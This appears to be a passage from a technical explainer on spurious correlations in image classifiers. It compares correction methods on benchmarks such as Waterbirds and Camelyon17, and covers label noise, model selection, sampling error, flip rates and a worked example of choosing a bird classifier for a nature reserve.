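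This was harder than Waterbirds for two reasons. The network learned the two spurious correlations at different speeds, so no single stopping time suited both. It also started from random weights, whereas most Waterbirds results come from networks pretrained on ImageNet. When Joshi and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from random weights, no method exceeded 52% worst-group accuracy, even when given the true groups. Good results on Waterbirds may therefore depend heavily on features learned in pretraining.

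### Results with wrong labels

Even a little label noise can matter because the minority groups are small. In Joshi and colleagues' coloured digits, only 0.5% of each class had a mismatched background. Corrupting 0.1% of the labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 64.4% for JTT, and from 74.8% to 56.9% for Group DRO. Group DRO loses accuracy even though it is given the true backgrounds, because each group is defined by label as well as background. Mislabelling a majority example puts it in another class's minority group, where Group DRO gives it extra weight.

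Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, tested higher rates of noise on Waterbirds. Their own method, POTER, compares the features of each training image with those of minority examples of the same class in a clean validation set, and gives similar images more weight. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" looks unlike the real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. AFR gives more weight to examples with a high loss, and KNN-RAD first corrects labels that disagree with those of similar images. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

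| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

When noise affected 60% of the minority groups' labels and no others, KNN-RAD fell to 7.5%, probably because most of the neighbours it used were also mislabelled. POTER still reached 78.3% because its validation set had correct labels and known groups, which a developer with no group labels lacks. The experiment shows how valuable a small clean reference set can be, but not how to infer groups from noisy data alone.

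### A test with eight counterexamples per group

The benchmarks above contain dozens or thousands of minority examples. Delzer and Bender, at the Technical University of Berlin, tested correction methods with far fewer, as a hospital might have to. They used five image datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
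| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain a tumour? | Colour cast of the hospital's slides |
| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the *symmetric* version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the *asymmetric* version, the feature is split 98 to 2 in one class and evenly in the other. In both versions, each minority group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles, which has 1,507 images, kept its natural imbalance.

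For each version they trained one ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM, then tried to correct it with five methods:

- *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers from each group.
- Group DRO continues training the whole network.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the spurious feature, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC penalizes sensitivity to that direction.
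- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) adds altered images that a teacher has labelled.

All but CFKD need group labels. Delzer and Bender ran these four once with the true labels and once with labels from *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which works as follows:

1. Compute a map for each image of how much each part of the image, or each internal feature, contributed to the prediction.
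2. Cluster the images by the similarity of their maps.
3. Have a person inspect the clusters and decide which ones reflect reliance on a spurious feature.

The table shows *average group accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. Where there are two figures, the first is for true group labels and the second for SpRAy labels:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
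|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
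| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

SpRAy often failed, giving no usable labels for four of the nine versions. On CelebA Blond, it grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender, and on Camelyon17 it picked out a black bar that appeared on a few slides. Even on the symmetric Smiling data, where it gave usable labels, only 6 of the 30 images it assigned to one minority group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand after many attempts. They knew which feature to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

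On the five versions where SpRAy worked, its labels lowered average group accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, depending on the method. That range understates the accuracy lost when groups are unknown, because it excludes the cases where SpRAy found nothing useful.

**CFKD did best on six of the nine versions.** It first makes a small, realistic change to an image to reverse the biased model's prediction. For example, it might make the watermark on a photograph of an unsmiling person more opaque until the model predicts "smiling". The teacher then checks whether the person is actually smiling. If not, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with the label "not smiling". This adds an example to a minority group that had only eight, and CFKD can do the same for a group that had none.

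The teacher therefore supplies outside knowledge that the pooled data lack by giving the correct label when the spurious feature changes and the useful one doesn't. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, who would have to judge about 4,000 pictures at the study's rate of four altered images per original. Delzer and Bender instead used a model trained on a balanced version of each dataset. A developer who had such a dataset could train on it directly, so CFKD is mainly of interest when the teacher is a person. The study doesn't measure how well a person would do.

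The size of CFKD's lead also depends on the measure. Over the nine versions, its average group accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC with true labels, and its worst-group accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 60.5%. CFKD didn't help on asymmetric Camelyon17, and the researchers couldn't find out why because they couldn't judge whether the altered tissue was realistic. Both researchers have co-written papers on CFKD, so a test by other researchers would be useful.

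The setup put DFR and Group DRO at a disadvantage. DFR normally uses held-out data, but here it had to reuse 32 training images on most datasets. The network usually classified all of them correctly, which left almost no loss to reduce. Group DRO had a similar problem because it started from the biased network instead of training a new one. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group.

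**The validation sets were too small to choose settings reliably.** On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected model scored 99% on the validation set and 55.3% on balanced test data. The researchers therefore chose settings by average group accuracy, but accuracy on a minority group with two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The symmetric versions have four minority-group images in total. A model that guessed would get all four right one time in 16, so a search over 100 settings could easily turn up several that do so by luck.

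This affected P-ClArC and RR-ClArC most, because they have many settings to tune. RR-ClArC scored 7 points higher on symmetric Squares with SpRAy labels than with true ones, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. On symmetric Smiling, the search with SpRAy labels produced a model about as good as the best one with true labels, but that model ranked twelfth on the mislabelled validation set. CFKD did not use group labels here either. It chose when to stop training by how often the teacher agreed that an altered image had changed class.

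## Selecting a model and checking the invariance

After training several models, a developer still has to choose one and show that it ignores the spurious feature. Comparing test scores helps only if models that use the feature score differently on the test data from models that ignore it.

### Can the test show a benefit?

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. If a second hospital also takes most of its X-rays after treatment, the model will do well there too, and could even score higher there than a model that relies on the lung's appearance.

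In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a test dataset misspecified if it doesn't include a shift that makes the spurious feature harmful. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, for a test to be useful, the spurious correlation must reverse in the test data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

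A small example shows how weak. Let a useful feature have average $y$ and variance 1, where the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. In training, a spurious feature has the same average and variance, and the two are independent given the label. A model trained on both gives them equal weight. If the average of the spurious feature becomes $cy$ in a new environment, that model's accuracy there is $\Phi\big((1+c)/\sqrt2\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function:

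| Average of the spurious feature | Model that uses both features | Model that ignores the spurious one |
|---|---|---|
| $y$, as in training | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| $0.5y$ | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| $0$ | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| $-y$ | 50.0% | 84.1% |

When the spurious signal is halved, the model that uses it still performs better. The invariant model performs better only when $c$ is below 0.41. Noise can also give the invariant model better performance, which happens at $c = 1$ once the variance of the spurious feature exceeds 3.

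Most of the datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited seem to fail the condition. Those datasets show *accuracy on the line*, a pattern in which models that do better on data like the training data also do better on the shifted data. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that this pattern disappears when a test meets their condition. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly argues that only one of DomainBed's seven datasets, Colored MNIST, is about spurious correlations. The finding that no method clearly beat ERM on DomainBed is therefore weak evidence against invariance training.

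But more suitable tests don't guarantee large gains. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test environment. The specialized methods beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was extreme, and they still did much worse than a model trained on data without the correlation.

A misspecified test set can also contain a useful subset that the average hides. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and searched each shifted test set for a large subset on which models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. The largest such subset made up about 75% of a set of chest X-rays, 50% of the comments in CivilComments, 25% of TerraIncognita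 and 6% of PACS. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays and −0.60 on the subset.

These shares don't measure how many images contain a misleading feature, because the search picked images that showed the pattern. But the pattern also held for models not used in the search, and random subsets did not show it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also produce a negative correlation, so spurious features are not the only possible cause.

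Few developers can train a thousand models to examine a test set, but if they know the spurious feature, they can train a classifier on that feature alone, for example on images of the background with the bird removed. If the classifier does no better than chance on the test data, relying on the feature does not improve a model's test score. If it does well, the developer should report results for each group separately or collect different data.

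### What information chose the model?

Many methods that train without group labels, including JTT, still use them to choose settings. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued, a method is incomplete without its selection rule, so a comparison should state which labels each model's developer had.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measured what remains without those labels. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and they trained more than 10,000 models. In the hardest setting, neither the training set nor the validation set had group labels. Methods that need groups used the classes instead, and the researchers chose settings by *worst-class accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any label. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data:

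| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average over 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO, with classes as groups | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.5% |
| CRT, which retrains the classifier on balanced classes | 76.3% | 69.6% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 66.2% |

Without group labels for validation, JTT lost almost all of its large advantage over ERM. It scored 2 points higher than ERM on Waterbirds and 9 points lower on CelebA.

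DFR kept an average gain of 6.3 points, but almost all of it came from four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of chest X-rays. On the other eight, its scores ranged from 2.6 points below ERM to 3.0 points above. Its Waterbirds result probably also benefited from retraining on the validation images, which have balanced backgrounds.

Yang and colleagues also compared rules for deciding when to stop training. On six datasets, stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points compared with the best possible choice, while stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points. They conclude that a good selection rule may make group labels unnecessary for validation.

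That conclusion is less secure for spurious features than the averages suggest. Yang and colleagues classify only two of the six datasets, CelebA and MetaShift, as having a spurious correlation. On CelebA, the worst-class rule lost 5.0 points, while selecting by average accuracy lost 18.6. On MetaShift, where the classes are not badly imbalanced, the losses were 1.5 and 1.9 points respectively, so the choice of rule hardly mattered. Much of the worst-class rule's success may come from correcting for rare classes.

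Like average accuracy, worst-class accuracy can choose the wrong model if the validation data contain the spurious correlation. Suppose one model is right about 85% of the birds on any background, while another is right about 99% on matching backgrounds and 40% on the others:

| Validation set | Model that ignores the background | Model that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% matching backgrounds | 85% | 96% |
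| 50% matching backgrounds | 85% | 69.5% |

The developer selects the first model only when using the balanced set. Collecting such a set requires knowing the spurious feature, even if the images have no group labels. Delzer and Bender's skewed validation sets had the same problem.

A more recent method avoids group labels but may need other information. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) used a model's mistakes to suggest which features to change. The method beat those that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars when it could choose from a library that was built for the benchmarks and already contained the right edits. When it had to generate its own edits, it beat ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the library's edits.

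Test data can also influence the choice of model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that this can happen even under DomainBed's rules, through the range of settings researchers choose to search. It recommends testing each method on several new environments.

### Is the difference larger than the sampling error?

Worst-group accuracy often rests on few examples. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$, the standard error of the accuracy measured on $n$ examples is

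$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, this gives:

| Examples in the group | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 50% to 90% |
| 130 | 4.0 points | 62% to 78% |
| 2,100 | 1.0 point | 68% to 72% |

The Waterbirds validation set has about 130 images of waterbirds on land, so a developer choosing between models with 70% and 72% accuracy on that group is mostly choosing at random.

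Two models tested on the same examples call for a slightly different calculation, because they often make the same mistakes. If only the first model is right on $b$ examples and only the second on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with standard error

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $n = 130$, $b = 12$ and $c = 8$, the first model leads by 3.1 points with a standard error of 3.4, so the data don't show which is better.

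Published improvements are often this small. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest worst-group accuracy on four image datasets. Its method leads the next best by 0.9 points on Waterbirds, 1.1 on MetaShift and 0.4 on Colored MNIST, and ties on CelebA. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land. If that is the worst group, an accuracy of 91.2% has a standard error of 1.1 points. The paper gives a spread of only 0.2 points, but this is the variation between training runs that all use the same test images, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on those images.

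Taking the lowest of several noisy scores also makes a model look worse than it is. If a model is 70% accurate in all four groups and each group has 20 test examples, its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 60%. Choosing the best of many settings has the opposite effect. If 20 settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 4 points, the best will appear about 7 points better than it is. The bias is smaller in practice because models make many of the same errors, but the final score should still come from examples that were not used to make the choice.

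Unlabelled data cannot yet replace additional labelled minority examples. Some algorithms predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels, for instance from the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these algorithms fail when the groups involve a strong spurious correlation. On individual categories of PACS, which have no such correlation, five of the algorithms ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. A model that relies on a misleading background can be confidently wrong, which may explain the difference.

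### How often does the output change?

High worst-group accuracy is only indirect evidence of invariance. The direct test is to count how often the predicted class changes within invariance pairs held out of training. This *flip rate* is best reported with accuracy, because a model that always predicts the same class has a flip rate of zero.

Editing an image can itself flip a prediction, so Alavi compares each edit with a placebo that uses the same operation, such as replacing a lake with another lake. If 9% of predictions change when a forest replaces the lake and 3% change when another lake does, about 6 percentage points reflect the type of background. Even with no flips in 130 pairs, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

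Counting flips misses changes that are too small to alter the predicted class. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, compare internal representations $g(x)$ instead:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x_1) - g(x_2)\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(x')\rVert}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ only in the tested feature, while $x$ and $x'$ are two random inputs. A value of 0 means full invariance, and a value near 1 means changing the feature moves the representation about as much as replacing the whole image. The denominator prevents a model from appearing invariant just because all its representations have small values.

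The pairs should include kinds of change that the training didn't use. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many methods produce representations that are invariant across the training environments but not in new ones. A developer who trained on pasted backgrounds could test on generated ones, and a developer who always put the user's opinion before the question in training could put it at the end in the test.

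Alavi shows how a flip rate can limit the error on altered data. A model can be wrong about an altered picture only if it was wrong about the original or changed its answer. If the edits preserve the label, the error on altered data is therefore at most the ordinary error plus the flip rate. With allowances for sampling error and faulty edits, the bound becomes

$$\text{error on altered data} \le \widehat{\text{err}} + \varepsilon_1 + \frac{\widehat\Gamma + \varepsilon_2}{1-\bar\delta}$$

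- $\widehat{\text{err}}$ is the measured error on ordinary examples.
- $\widehat\Gamma$ is the measured flip rate.
- $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ allow for sampling error.
- $\bar\delta$ is an upper limit on the share of edits that changed the correct label, which the developer estimates by checking a sample by hand.

Suppose a model has an ordinary error of 8% on 1,000 examples and a flip rate of 5% on 1,000 pairs, and a check of 200 edits finds no faults. Both sampling allowances are then 4.5 points and $\bar\delta$ is 2%. At 95% confidence, the error on altered data is at most 22%. The two measured rates add up to 13%, and most of the difference comes from sample size.

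The guarantee applies only to the kinds of edit in the test, used one at a time. It also assumes that whoever accepts or rejects the edits doesn't favour certain pictures. If difficult edits are more likely to be rejected, the measured flip rate will be too low.

Faulty edits do more damage in training than in testing. In Alavi's linear model, suppose the useful feature matches the label 95% of the time and a spurious feature that the edits don't change matches it 90% of the time. Some group then fails if more than 5.6% of the edits are faulty. If the edits change every spurious feature, the limit rises to 50%. In a simulation without label noise, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had fitted that edit. A penalty on large weights restored some tolerance to faulty edits.

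### What has the training damaged?

Lower accuracy on ordinary data is the easiest harm to measure, but accuracy alone can miss a rise in false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case *precision*, the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are sick, and count the sick and the healthy as the two groups:

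| | Sick patients found | Healthy patients flagged | Worst-group accuracy | Precision for "sick" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 50 | 20 of 950 | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 42 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 80% | 18% |

Model B has much higher worst-group accuracy, but four in five of its alarms are false. A hospital might still prefer it for a first screening, though not for deciding whom to treat.

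A model can also ignore changes that should matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a reversible image network. They combined the class scores from one picture with the rest of the final activations from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. The new picture looked like the second one but received exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first.

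The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a standard ResNet-18, so the network was not unusually inaccurate. A search for similar pictures also succeeded on an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the usual classification loss, which does not train a network to use every feature that distinguishes the classes once a few are enough.

The experiment shows that an accurate model can be extremely insensitive to changes in its input. It doesn't show how often a model misses an ordinary change, because these networks had no invariance training and the pictures were artificial. Invariance training can make the problem worse if its pairs differ in something useful, and Speicher and colleagues found that the wrong invariances can make a representation less useful for a new task. A developer should therefore also test pairs in which the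 answer *should* change, such as a duck and a sparrow on the same background. For a language model, the developer can test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since consistency training can make a model refuse both.

### Does the model now depend on another spurious feature?

Removing one spurious feature can expose another. Li and colleagues documented this in 2023 and called it the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi explains it with a linear model in which each feature adds to the correct label's score when it agrees with that label and subtracts when it disagrees. The model is right if the total is positive.

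Suppose the car in a photograph contributes 2, the background 1.5 and a second object, such as a traffic light, 2.5. Training on varied backgrounds removes the background's contribution:

| Misleading features | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4.5 |
| Background | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second object | 1 | −0.5 |
| Both | −2 | −0.5 |

The background and the car together used to outweigh a misleading object. Without the background, the model gets those pictures wrong. The worst total has nevertheless improved from −2 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that in this linear setting worst-group accuracy can't fall as the edits cover more spurious features. A developer who tracks only worst-group accuracy would therefore miss the new failure. The failure occurs here even if the model gives the object no extra weight, unlike in Khani and Liang's example with two correlated features.

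Alavi's simulations compared 19,200 combinations of covered features and groups. Accuracy fell in 98.4% of the cases where the theory predicted a fall. When only half of the training inputs had edits, accuracy fell in only 35% of such cases, because the model kept some weight on the feature that the edits were supposed to remove. Accuracy also fell in deep networks trained on images with several planted features.

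Testing one feature at a time can miss a model's dependence on spurious features. If the useful feature adds 5 to the score and two spurious features add 3 each, reversing either spurious feature leaves a score of 5, but reversing both lowers it to −1, which changes the predicted class if the threshold is zero. The developer should therefore test combinations and check for changes in the score as well as the predicted class. Even then, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known spurious features.

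### A worked verdict

Suppose a nature reserve wants to use a bird classifier on photographs from its own cameras. A developer has trained one model with ERM and another on birds pasted onto random backgrounds, and tested both on photographs from three other reserves. Some of the training photographs came from a photography club whose watermark appears mostly on pictures of waterbirds.

| Test | ERM | Random backgrounds |
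|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs like the training data (2,000) | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Worst group at the new reserves: waterbirds on land (130) | 62% | 78% |
| Prediction changes with a new pasted background (500 pairs) | 24% | 3% |
| Prediction changes with a new generated background (500 pairs) | 22% | 9% |
| Prediction changes with a generated background of the same type (500 pairs) | 2% | 2% |
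| Prediction changes when a waterbird replaces a landbird (500 pairs) | 81% | 90% |
| Accuracy on landbirds in forests with the club's watermark (200) | 90% | 76% |

A classifier trained only on backgrounds gets 49% of the new reserves' photographs right, so using the background doesn't help on this test. The developer chose both models' settings with 600 other photographs with labelled backgrounds. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the method would work without such labels.

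The gain on waterbirds on land is real. Of the 130 birds, the new model corrects 28 of the old model's mistakes and makes 8 new ones, so its accuracy is 15 points higher, with a standard error of 4.4 points. The new model also responds more reliably when the bird changes, so it hasn't become invariant to the background by ignoring the birds.

The 3% flip rate was measured with the kind of edit used in training. With generated backgrounds, the rate is 9%, about 7 points above the placebo. The developer can fairly say that the model relies on the background much less, but not that it ignores the background.

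The watermark result limits where the reserve can use the new model. The ERM model could use a forest background to recognize a landbird despite a misleading watermark, but the new model can't. The reserve's own cameras add no watermark, so the new model is the better choice for their images if the reserve accepts 78% accuracy on waterbirds on land. The reserve shouldn't use it on the club's photographs until the developer has covered the watermarks in the training images, retrained the model and repeated the tests on new pictures.
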